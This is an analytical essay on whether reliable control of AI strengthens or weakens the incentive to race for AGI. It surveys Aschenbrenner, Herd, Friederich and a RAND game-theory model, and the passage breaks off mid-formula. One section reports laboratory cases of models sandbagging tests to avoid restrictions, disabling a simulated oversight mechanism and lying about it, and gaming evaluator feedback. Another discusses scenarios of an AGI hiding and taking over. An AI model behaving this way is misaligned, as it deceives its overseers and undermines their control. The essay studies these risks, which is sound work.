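# How reliable control over AI changes the incentive to win an AI race

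## What reliable control means and what the winner of a race would gain

In an AI race, states or companies hurry to build very powerful AI before their rivals do. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people across nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Racing means sacrificing safety work for speed, while restraint means going slower or pausing to reduce risk. The case for racing has official backing in the United States. A commission that advises Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style program in 2024, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but think it far from clear that China has entered such a race.

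Racing to build a very powerful AI makes sense for a participant only if the winner can use it, which depends on whether people can get it to obey them. If control over AI became reliable, states and companies might relax, because they would no longer fear the worst accident. They might also race harder, because the winner's AI would be more valuable to its owner and less dangerous to switch on.

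### The prize

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Such a lead is expected to come from large groups of AI systems that can do most human work. These systems could speed up science, industry and government decision-making, and a state far ahead in those areas would in time be far ahead in weapons too.

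In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage that a state could gain from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent would survive. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could also overcome that deterrent, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly would be a fully decisive advantage, and writers on the subject disagree about whether AI could provide one.

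Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, argue that the winner gains something only if some person or organisation remains in control of the leading AI. They use this to challenge the hope that one side could gain a large lead through an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. They argue that the speed needed to create such a lead would also make loss of control more likely.

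### Control, obedience and benevolence

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that even people who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Getting a result by luck, such as winning a lottery, does not count as control, and neither does getting a result that would have come about anyway, such as the sunrise. Control in this sense is a matter of degree, and one always has to ask who has it.

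Who has control matters a great deal in a race. Suppose a government has a perfectly obedient superintelligence and a neighbour can no longer achieve its own goals. The neighbour has lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense, although no AI has disobeyed anybody. The argument about racing needs a narrower definition based on the AI's owner. Reliable control means that the AI does what its owner intends and that the owner can correct or stop it. Loss of control means that a powerful AI acts against its owner's wishes and nobody can stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control similarly, but also includes cases where people could regain control only at extreme cost.

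Intent alignment is the main technical route to reliable control. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Paul Christiano described it as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An intent-aligned system can still misunderstand an order or make a mistake, so reliable control also requires competence and a working means of correction. An owner can also try to contain an untrusted system by monitoring it and limiting its permissions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that most researchers expect such methods to work only up to a certain level of capability.

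Alignment can fail in training without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Experts disagree widely about what such failures imply for far more capable systems. Some consider loss of control implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

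An obedient AI pursues its owner's aims, good or bad, whereas a benevolent AI would pursue good ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use the example of a would-be dictator. Someone who cannot control an AGI cannot use it to set up a totalitarian state, because it will not reliably carry out the plan. Control would give that person more power than any present technology does, and nothing in the technology would stop them from misusing it. They think the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse varies with the alignment method and the social setting, so successful alignment need not lead to misuse.

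A benevolent AI would presumably be less useful to a conqueror, since it could refuse an order to subjugate neighbouring countries. But Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that puts their own interests above humanity's. If they are right, successfully controlling AI in a race would mostly mean making it obedient.

### Two systems of equal ability

Suppose a government asks an AI to design a new missile defence. An AI under reliable control delivers the design, points out the weaknesses it finds and revises the plan when the engineers object. An equally capable AI that isn't under reliable control might produce the same design, but it might instead report that the problem has no solution, hand over a design with a hidden flaw, or use the laboratory's computing power for something nobody requested.

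The government would struggle to find out which of these had happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a misaligned system might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown, and laboratory tests have produced small versions of such behaviour. Some models scored below their usual level on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Others, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The settings were contrived, and in most such tests the models failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Rendall and colleagues cite a less contrived case, a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

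An unreliable system can still be useful, because engineers can check some of its work. If it designs a missile defence, for example, the design loses less value when they can test it on dummy warheads than when its first real test is a war. But the further the system's understanding exceeds its owner's, the less these checks can catch. A government may therefore own the most capable AI in the world and still be unable to count on any lead over its rivals.

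Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every state, while a state that keeps control of a highly capable AI directly threatens the survival of its peers. Rivals therefore have cause for alarm in both cases. But the owner is endangered if it loses control and gains an advantage if it keeps it, which is why control affects the incentive to race.

### Four quantities

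The arguments and models in this field differ a good deal in form, but nearly all of them vary the same four quantities:

- The chance of being first is the probability that a given side finishes ahead. Racing raises it, unless the rival speeds up just as much.
- The first-mover gap is the difference in value between being first and being second. It grows when the winner gains more, and also when the loser suffers more.
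- The chance of control is the probability that the AI built by the winner does in fact serve the winner. Haste tends to lower it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if development runs twice as fast, safety researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before the next one replaces it.
- The shared loss is the harm that falls on all sides, winner and loser alike, if the winner loses control.

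Authors who agree on this list can still draw different conclusions from it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of rival superpowers, implies that a moratorium becomes possible when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger catastrophe deters nobody once a race is under way, because it would also harm the side that waited. In Tan's account, even a slim chance of controlling the AI is better than the second mover's chance, which is zero. Both models depend on the chance of control that decision-makers believe in, which may be far from the true one.

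### How control could strengthen the incentive, and how doubt could

Reliable control affects the incentive to race by widening the gap between finishing first and finishing second. While control is in doubt, the side that finishes first may be unable to direct what it has built, and if the result is a catastrophe for everyone, first and second place are worth about the same. With reliable control, the winner can use its AI for its own ends, and the loser has to live beside a rival that can do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a practical conclusion in *Want to win the AGI race?*, suggesting that the ability to align an AGI could well be the "binding constraint" on deploying it.

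Reliable control also weakens each side's reason to be cautious. It lowers the shared loss each side expects by making an accident less likely, even if the accident would be just as terrible as before. Fear of that accident gave each side a self-interested reason to go slowly, even without goodwill towards its rival or trust in a treaty.

Either effect could occur without the other. Reliable control would raise the value of winning even if a failed AI did nothing useful and harmed no one. It would also remove a reason for delay even if the winner gained only a modest commercial lead.

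How much the loss of caution matters depends on whether actors fear losing control of AI more than falling behind a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Doubt about control does little to restrain officials who think this way, so removing that doubt would not change their behavior much.

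Doubt about control can also increase the incentive to race, when an actor distrusts its rival's safety work. Rendall and colleagues note that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everybody, and a developer that considers itself careful can conclude that the world is safer if it wins the race. In 2024 Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument for the United States, saying that a healthy lead would give the country time to work on alignment when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the government would want to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

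The argument from distrust also requires each actor to rate its own chance of controlling AI above its rival's. Two rivals can easily both do that, and then both race in the name of safety. If control were reliable for whoever built the AI, this motive would disappear, but the wider first-mover gap would remain. The definitions do not determine which of the two matters more.

### Two games

Much of the literature frames the choice between racing and restraint as one of two simple games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. In a coordination game, sometimes called a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other holds back, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table gives each side's best reply.

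| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race, because being alone in front is better than joint restraint | Race, because being left behind is the worst outcome |
| Coordination game | Hold back, because joint restraint is better than being alone in front | Race, because being left behind is the worst outcome |

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, includes an invented case in which two AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each must decide whether to finish its alignment work or rush to release. If both delay, they ship safer products and probably split the market. If only one rushes, it takes nearly all the business and investor credit, and the manager at the cautious firm may have their team cut severely. If both rush, they release poorly aligned systems worldwide, which the manager ranks below joint delay but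 above waiting alone.

A prisoner's dilemma differs from a coordination game only in that a state does best by racing when its rival holds back. A state that fears its own AI has a reason not to race even when it could win easily. If reliable control removes that fear and makes winning more valuable, the same state may prefer to race while its rival holds back. Reliable control could therefore turn a coordination game between two rivals into a prisoner's dilemma without making them any more hostile to each other.

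Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to move the game in the other direction, away from a prisoner's dilemma. They start with one in which racing alone is worth 4 to the racer, joint restraint 3 to each side, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because a hurried race is risky, and the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With the new payoffs, a racer does as well as a restrained actor if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so racing never leaves an actor worse off. In a true coordination game, racing alone must be worth less than joint restraint. Fear of losing control could create that difference, and reliable control would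 remove it.

Even in a coordination game, an actor that is sure its rival will race has reason to race too, because most of the danger would exist whether or not it joined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do against a rival that is certain to race, but they deny that any real rival is certain to. They argue that a state that starts racing makes its opponent more likely to follow, by convincing the opponent that restraint would leave it at the first state's mercy.

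## Aschenbrenner, Herd and Friederich: one premise, opposite advice

Three writers accept that whoever controls a powerful AI can use its power, but they give very different advice. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to solve alignment so that it can win the race. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, thinks researchers can probably make AGI obedient, but fears what its owners will then do to each other. The philosopher Simon Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment*, suggests that democracies should not build AGI that obeys its operators. They disagree mainly about who will own the first AGI and what will happen once it exists.

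### Permission to deploy

Aschenbrenner wrote *Want to win the AGI race?* in March 2023, partly for readers who care more about winning than about safety. He shares their fear of China getting AGI first, since AGI might bring economic growth above 30% a year and a decisive advantage. But he thinks reckless racing would fail even as a way to win, because the owner of an AGI needs other people's permission to use it. If experts widely believed that a system had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, he doubts that society would let anyone switch it on. Journalists, employees, company boards and the national security establishment would all oppose it. He cites the covid pandemic as a precedent, because Americans seemed to be ignoring the virus in February 2020 and the country was in lockdown a few weeks later.

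The obstacle would remain even if nobody feared extinction, because a company could hardly use a model across the economy without some assurance that it would obey the law. The evidence of safety would have to convince most other people, not just the developer. In a companion essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner explains that no such evidence was in sight because current methods rely on people to judge an AI's work, and people cannot reliably judge superhuman work.

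In this argument, the public restrains the developer, and the AI's own behaviour matters only indirectly. Even a developer with a perfectly obedient AGI could not deploy it without proving that it was obedient, unless the developer could deploy in secret or ignore public opinion. The argument therefore fits a company selling a product much better than an army, and it fits an authoritarian government worst.

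Aschenbrenner answers part of this problem. He concedes that the response to covid was incompetent and that the response to AGI may achieve nothing. But even if public pressure blocked deployment in only half of all plausible futures, a convincing alignment method would be worth a great deal to its owner. This is a good reply about commercial incentives. It also gives the United States a reason to work on alignment even if China faces no public pressure, since a solution would remove an American disadvantage. In that case, though, doubt about control would restrain only the United States.

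In a footnote he asks whether companies would keep alignment methods secret once those methods became a competitive advantage. The essay leaves the question open, but the answer matters because a secret method would make its owner's AI usable while rivals kept using unreliable systems. The first-mover gap would grow, and everyone would still face the shared loss from a rival's failure.

### From commercial advantage to military dominance

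In 2024 Aschenbrenner extended the argument from markets to war. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, describes billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Fortune (2025) compared the essay's purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert American leaders to the Soviet threat.

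All of this assumes that the automated scientists follow instructions. In another chapter, *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner calls reliable control of AI far more capable than people an unsolved but solvable problem. His plan is to align systems somewhat more capable than people, check them as well as possible, and then have them do most of the alignment research for their successors. He distinguishes the technical ability to steer a model from the choice of values to steer it towards. Developers need that ability whichever values they choose, because without it nobody could make a model follow even a simple rule such as obeying the law.

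The public obstacle of 2023 has nearly disappeared from this account. Aschenbrenner now expects armies to build AI into their critical systems within a few years, since an army that refused would be at the mercy of one that didn't. He writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that with a lead of only two months, the United States would almost certainly race through the most dangerous period. He does not present this as a change of mind, but the two works differ on whether doubt about control restrains anybody. In the earlier work doubt can stop deployment, while in the later one it slows a state down only if the state is far enough ahead to delay without losing its lead.

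Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty before the race is over. He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, a few months of secret work might bring a decisive advantage, so each side would be too tempted to cheat and too afraid that the other would. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on building its own.

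A weakness of this order of events is that the rival would have to trust an unenforceable promise from a state that had just become completely dominant. If the temptation of a decisive advantage is strong enough to make a state break a treaty with an equal, it would probably also make it break a promise to a defeated rival. China could foresee this, and would have reason to race harder or, as Aschenbrenner himself expects, to consider attacking American computing centres before the gap became permanent.

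A similar difficulty arises inside the winning country. In another chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that a private company should not command superintelligence, because its chief executive might be able to overthrow the government. He wants a government project constrained by the usual courts, laws and military norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders. Yet the future dictatorship he describes relies on robotic soldiers and police that never refuse an order. If an elected government replaced its soldiers with such machines, it would also lose the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse illegal orders.

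Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), found Aschenbrenner's dated predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security-minded response he had expected. Dubach also notes that the case for a government takeover of the laboratories assumes an AI that stays controllable, and that research on deceptive AI behaviour has weakened his optimism about this. The political misses may hurt the argument more, because it depends on a government that builds a long lead and then uses part of it for safety.

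### Herd's first step: AGI that takes orders

Herd starts from the expectation that AGI will do what particular people tell it to, which is roughly the outcome Aschenbrenner hopes for. He gives two reasons. First, the people who run AGI projects tend to like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. Second, he thinks an AI that follows instructions is easier to build safely than one with good values of its own, because its owner can notice and correct mistakes along the way.

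Some observers think this step is already happening. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) argues that language models have turned out nice and somewhat naive, like very clever twelve-year-olds, even as developers trained them harder. But this evidence comes from models whose work people can still mostly check, and the laboratory cases of deception and sabotage count against the paper's claim. Herd says he would be shocked if current training were enough for agents smarter than people, and he expects developers to add further safeguards. Even so, he put humanity's overall odds at only about 50–50.

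A commenter on Herd's post objected that the leading closed laboratories publicly favour AI that refuses harmful requests. If they succeed in building it, owners might not get unconditional obedience. But a model that refuses a customer's request may still obey the company that trained it. Another commenter pointed out that anyone with a copy of an openly released model can train it to stop refusing, with little loss of ability. Herd's first step seems fairly plausible if alignment works at all.

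### Using the first AGI to prevent all others

The first owner then has to choose whether to let others catch up. In writing on AI risk, a "pivotal act" is a single decisive intervention, usually by the first owner of an AGI, who uses it to stop anyone else from building another. A common example is a swarm of microscopic robots that melts the world's AI chips. Herd expects early AGI to be too weak for that, so its owner would have to use more ordinary methods, such as breaking into rival projects to sabotage their software and then monitoring the world to prevent new projects.

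He sees several ways this could go wrong. The sabotage might fail. A nuclear power that realised its rival was taking permanent control of the future might threaten war, and the threats might escalate. Or the owner might never try. In a comment on *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a post about how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presents its warnings, Herd suggests that developers would probably lack either the nerve or the means. Governments would be bolder, but their attempts would carry a greater risk of nuclear escalation.

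One commenter on Herd's post gave further reasons to doubt that anyone would attempt a pivotal act. It would be a crime, the big laboratories mostly obey the law, and there have been no leaks or hints of such plans. The United States did not attack the Soviet atomic project either, although doing so might have preserved its monopoly. The commenter thought it unreasonable to be more than about 80% confident that the American government would manage to block every rival project. The commenter also thought Herd was too quick to invoke nuclear war, given almost eighty years of conflicts without nuclear escalation. Herd replied that there had been at least two close calls, and that each time one person declined to follow the firing protocol.

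Another commenter found a contradiction in Herd's argument. Herd says that a pivotal act would be difficult, but also that once AGI has spread, whoever attacks first will probably win. A winning attack must stop others from building AGI that could overturn the result, which makes it a pivotal act. So if such attacks are easy, the first owner of AGI can carry one out, and if they are hard, a later attacker cannot win either.

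Herd answers that an act can succeed and still be bloody, so decent people will put it off and the worst owner may be the one who goes ahead. This changes the claim, since the obstacle is now reluctance rather than a lack of means. The original version can also survive if the two attacks happen at different times. An early AGI might be too weak to stop every rival, while its descendants a few years later might be strong enough, and by then many people would own one. That version requires AGI to spread before it becomes capable of winning outright.

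According to a further comment, people use "pivotal act" both for taking control of the world forever and for merely preventing others from doing so in the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. Either would intensify the race. If the winner can keep everyone else from ever having an AGI, the losers must live without one on the winner's terms, and the gap between first and second place is about as large as it can be. A state will feel this pressure even if it plans no such act itself, as long as it believes that its rival might carry one out. That belief requires confidence that the rival's AI would obey.

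### When obedient AGIs spread

If no one performs a pivotal act, Herd expects more and more people to acquire AGIs that can make themselves more intelligent without human help (recursive self-improvement). He expects that someone will eventually tell their AGI to hide and take over. It would build factories that copy themselves, underground or away from Earth if necessary, use them to become more capable, and develop weapons until it found one that would work. Herd describes this as a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, with a growing number of players. He thinks the likely results are extinction or a permanent dystopia, and that the cruellest owners have an advantage because better people hesitate.

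The most important objection here is that attack may not have much advantage over defence. A commenter accepted that biotechnology favours the attacker but saw no reason to assume that every other field does too. If many people have AGIs, the defenders together would have far more resources than one rogue owner, and self-copying factories would be as useful to them as to the attacker. Herd replied that the attacker starts growing first, because responsible owners will be slow to turn the Earth or the moon over to military production. He added that releasing a large amount of energy is easier than building something that withstands it, but conceded that the balance is unknown. Another participant called the question a "giant crux" and could find almost no literature on it, only an old forum post and a personal Twitter poll with 30 votes.

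In a footnote, Herd quotes Eli Tyre's analysis of when a pre-emptive pivotal act would be necessary. AGIs in conflict would have to end up using a kind of weapon that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone would have to be able to develop and use that weapon cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these assumptions are reasonable because of adverse selection, presumably meaning that an attacker would look for whichever weapon met the conditions. This is a serious point, since an attacker needs only one approach that defenders haven't covered, but it doesn't show that such a weapon exists.

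The plan to hide also has practical limits. One commenter noted that an AI that helps with research and training runs, unlike one that can directly rewrite itself, would still need either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to conceal, or extremely precise manufacturing. Herd agreed that his scenario has to wait at least until robots of roughly human ability are on sale, though he expected that within ten years. Governments might act in the meantime, but Herd worries that after a few quiet years they would instead conclude that the spread of AGI is harmless.

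Another commenter argued that if progress is gradual, as Herd assumes, several laboratories should develop similar AGIs at about the same time, and what the first owner decides would matter less. The commenter also expected the public to be thoroughly alarmed by then, after years of visible disruption. Herd replied that a world of many AGIs is the danger he is describing, so it cannot be the remedy. That is fair if attack has the advantage over defence. If it doesn't, several owners of similar strength could hold each other in check, much as nuclear powers do, and being first by a few months would be worth much less. Herd's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence, which he admits he knows little about.

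One commenter was more hopeful because each owner would have superhuman advice. Even an obedient AI could warn its owner that a struggle for dominance was likely to end in disaster and that cooperation would serve the owner better. Owners would hear this unless they ordered their AIs to be quiet. Herd liked the idea but was not sure the advice would be true, because cooperation might not be the better option for each of many armed owners.

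### How Herd changed his conclusion

Two days after posting, Herd revised his forecast. He now thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at considerable risk. He still believed a handful of governments with superintelligence could coexist for a time, but not indefinitely. He hoped the first owners would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely to win over other governments, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They could later use their obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values that wouldn't need an owner.

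This brings Herd fairly close to Aschenbrenner, who also wants the leading power to share benefits and enforce nonproliferation. Aschenbrenner trusts an American-led alliance to do this and urges it to win, while Herd hopes that whoever wins will be decent. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd described a comment he was drafting in 2025 for the White House's science and technology office. He expected officials to grasp AGI's importance for national security, and hoped they would do so early enough to slow its spread, preferably together with China. An agreement between the two governments would at least avoid relying on the character of a single winner.

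### Friederich: the danger does not end when alignment succeeds

Friederich reaches the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner by considering a longer period. He borrows Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which arise while the world moves from one condition to another, and state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a given condition. Misaligned AGI is mainly a transition risk, which may be very high at first but falls to almost nothing once people know how to build AGI that obeys. Obedient AGI is mainly a state risk, because somebody could misuse it for as long as it exists.

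Friederich describes three forms that misuse could take. An operator could use AGI as a weapon more versatile than a nuclear arsenal. A dictator could use it to remove every internal and external threat to the regime, and perhaps to extend the dictator's life and avoid a succession struggle. Or a ruler could hand so much authority to an obedient AGI that people lost control of it after all. Friederich argues that some catastrophic misuse is probable in time, even if the first operators are benevolent, because power may corrupt them and others will eventually replace them. He does not claim that any one of the three forms is likely.

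The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be about 37%, and it would keep falling. But the conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying up. If institutions or defences improved fast enough, the total risk could stay low however long people waited. Friederich therefore has to show that the obvious protections would not work, and he considers several:

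- **A balance between several owners.** He doubts that it would be stable. Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear line between using a weapon and not using it, whereas a hostile AGI could work through covert and deniable actions.
- **A ban on AGI.** It would be hard to define and intrusive to enforce, and it would not bind developers in other countries.
- **Legal limits on who may use AGI and for what.** These are familiar from weapons and state secrets. But if a leader ignored the limits, an obedient AGI would offer no resistance. Friederich compares it to a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law.

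The last of these comparisons directly answers Aschenbrenner's trust in the chain of command, but it is only partly convincing. A country could divide command of its AGI systems among several institutions, so that no single leader's wishes were decisive. Friederich would presumably reply that a leader with the strongest system could overrule the others.

### AGI that nobody commands

Friederich's alternative, which he calls symbiosis, is AGI that serves society without belonging to anyone. Such an AGI would respect human and civil rights, contribute to welfare and resist any individual who tried to take it over. He models it on existing institutions such as academia, whose own norms help it withstand pressure from powerful people, and constitutional courts, which can restrain the government of the day.

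The proposal runs into the technical problem it was meant to bypass. As Aschenbrenner points out, developers need a way to instil any constraint in a superhuman system, and "resist takeover by individuals" is a demanding one. An AGI that resists its operators may also resist correction when its designers have made a mistake. Friederich accepts that it might develop unpredictable preferences of its own, but he offers no method for keeping them harmless. A commenter on Herd's post raised the same concern about AI with built-in values, that if people choose the wrong ones, they may be unable to reverse the choice.

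Herd and Friederich also disagree about whether to build obedient AI first. Herd thinks obedience is the safer first target, and would attempt good values later with the obedient AI's help. Friederich worries that the later step would never come, because copies of obedient AGI would spread and its owners would not give up their power. If he thought concentrated power was the greater danger, he would have democracies regulate developers immediately and skip obedient AGI. If he thought misalignment was the greater danger, he would have them slow down or pause.

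Under Friederich's design, a state could not command its AGI and so could not use it to conquer anyone. Finishing first would therefore be worth less, and a rival would have less to fear from finishing second. But each side would have to believe that the other had given up command, and either could gain by secretly building an obedient version. Friederich's outline also still involves a race, since it begins with democracies developing AGI, preferably faster than other states. He acknowledges that this haste would be very dangerous if misalignment turned out to be the larger risk.

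## The RAND model: when lower risk removes the basis for restraint

Aschenbrenner, Herd and Friederich do not use a formal model, so it is hard to tell how far the risk would have to fall, or the prize to grow, before a cautious state decided to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, offers a model simple enough to work through by hand. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits the paper with combining the prisoner's dilemma and coordination game views of the race, which earlier writers had set against each other.

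### Four numbers and a switch

Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose once, at the same moment, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. Four numbers determine the payoffs:

- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second, which comes from adopting the AGI that the other country built. A − B is the first-mover gap.
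- x is the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, whichever of them wins. It is a broad version of the shared loss, covering misuse and conflict between great powers as well as loss of control.

The table gives one country's expected payoff. The other country's payoffs mirror it.

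| | If the rival keeps to the baseline | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. The country does better by accelerating if

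(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than c, the country does better to hold back, and the game is a coordination game.

If its rival accelerates, the country bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so c does not affect its choice. Accelerating still brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. Joint acceleration is therefore an equilibrium in both games, meaning neither country can do better by changing course alone.

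Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any of the four numbers, so they have not shown that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, despite their paper's title. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the RAND newsletter that announced the work, claims only that a prisoner's dilemma could arise between the United States and China.

### What reliable control does to the numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 30, with 10 of c coming from loss of control and 20 from misuse and war. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16, which is less than c. Each country gets 60 if both hold back and 46 if it accelerates alone, so restraint holds as long as each expects the other to hold back.

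If researchers make control fully reliable, c falls by 10 and A may also rise. The next table separates the two effects, with A rising to 160 where the prize grows.

| | Gain from accelerating | Shared cost c | Best reply to a cautious rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control in doubt | 16 | 30 | Hold back |
| Only the risk falls | 16 | 20 | Hold back |
| Only the prize grows | 28 | 30 | Hold back |
| Both change | 28 | 20 | Accelerate |

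In this example, neither effect alone is enough to end restraint, but the two together are. The result also depends on how much of c comes from misuse and war. If they accounted for 30 instead of 20, restraint would survive reliable control even with the larger prize, and if they accounted for only 10, it would fail without any change in the prize. When control improves, a state that mainly fears a disobedient AI loses most of its reason for caution, but a state that mainly fears war or terrorism does not.

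Control could also change x. Abraham and colleagues mention that hasty development might cause minor accidents, and that a public backlash might then stall the country responsible. This resembles Aschenbrenner's early argument about permission to deploy. If reliable control prevented such accidents, a hasty country would be more likely to win. In the example, lowering x from 0.3 to 0.2 while keeping A at 100 raises the gain to 24, which exceeds a shared cost of 20.

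In the model, the countries bear c only if one of them accelerates, so c represents only the additional harm from haste. If AGI were just as likely to escape control after careful development as after a rushed programme, that danger would add nothing to c, however terrible it was. Doubt about control therefore gives a country reason to slow down only if it thinks the extra time would reduce the danger.

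Control can leave both countries better off even when it strengthens the incentive to race. With both changes in the example, the countries race and each can expect 70, compared with 60 under restraint when control was in doubt. Each would get 90 if they could still hold back. But suppose control widened the gap by making second place worse, with A staying at 100 and B falling to −40. (The RAND model requires B to be positive, but only the gap between A and B matters for the switch to racing.) The gain from accelerating would again be 28, but each country could expect only 10 from the race, so both would be worse off than when they expected 60 under restraint.

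### One chance that moves both the prize and the loss

Abraham and colleagues assume that c does not depend on A or B, and they list this as a limitation. It matters here because a single improvement in control can change both sides of the inequality. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, models this connection. Each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, each gets 0. If either builds, the winner's AI is misaligned with probability q, in which case both sides suffer a disaster worth D. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L.

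If the rival pauses, the expected value of building is (1 − q)W + qD, where q is the probability of disaster, W is the value of winning and D is the (negative) value of a disaster. This is positive when q is below W / (W + |D|), and building is then better than pausing. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, D = −9), the threshold is 10%. Reducing q from 20% to 5% would raise the value of building alone from −1 to 0.5, so a pause that each side would have kept out of self-interest would need enforcement.

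The post presents this as good news for a treaty, since Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. By the same formula, though, progress on alignment makes a treaty harder to keep. The threshold also depends on how much leaders value winning. One commenter suggested that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. W could then be very large, and even a considerable risk might not deter them.

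The fear of coming second has different effects in the two models. In the forum post, L has no effect on the threshold, because if both sides pause there is no race for either to lose. In the RAND model, somebody still wins even if both sides go slowly, so a worse second place increases the temptation to accelerate. Fear of a rival's obedient AI is therefore a much stronger reason to break an agreement to go slowly than to break a complete halt that the rival is known to be keeping.

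### Repeated choices

Governments can revise their AI plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace in every round. A round could represent a year. In each round, AGI arrives with probability 1 − p, and the game ends with the payoffs above. Otherwise, both countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and choose again. Each gets C if both kept to the baseline and D if both accelerated. If only one accelerated, it gets F and the other gets E.

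In the simpler variant, each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. On average the countries then collect interim returns for p / (1 − p) rounds, which is nine rounds if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and one round if it has a 50% chance. Joint restraint is an equilibrium if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < [p / (1 − p)] × (C − F).

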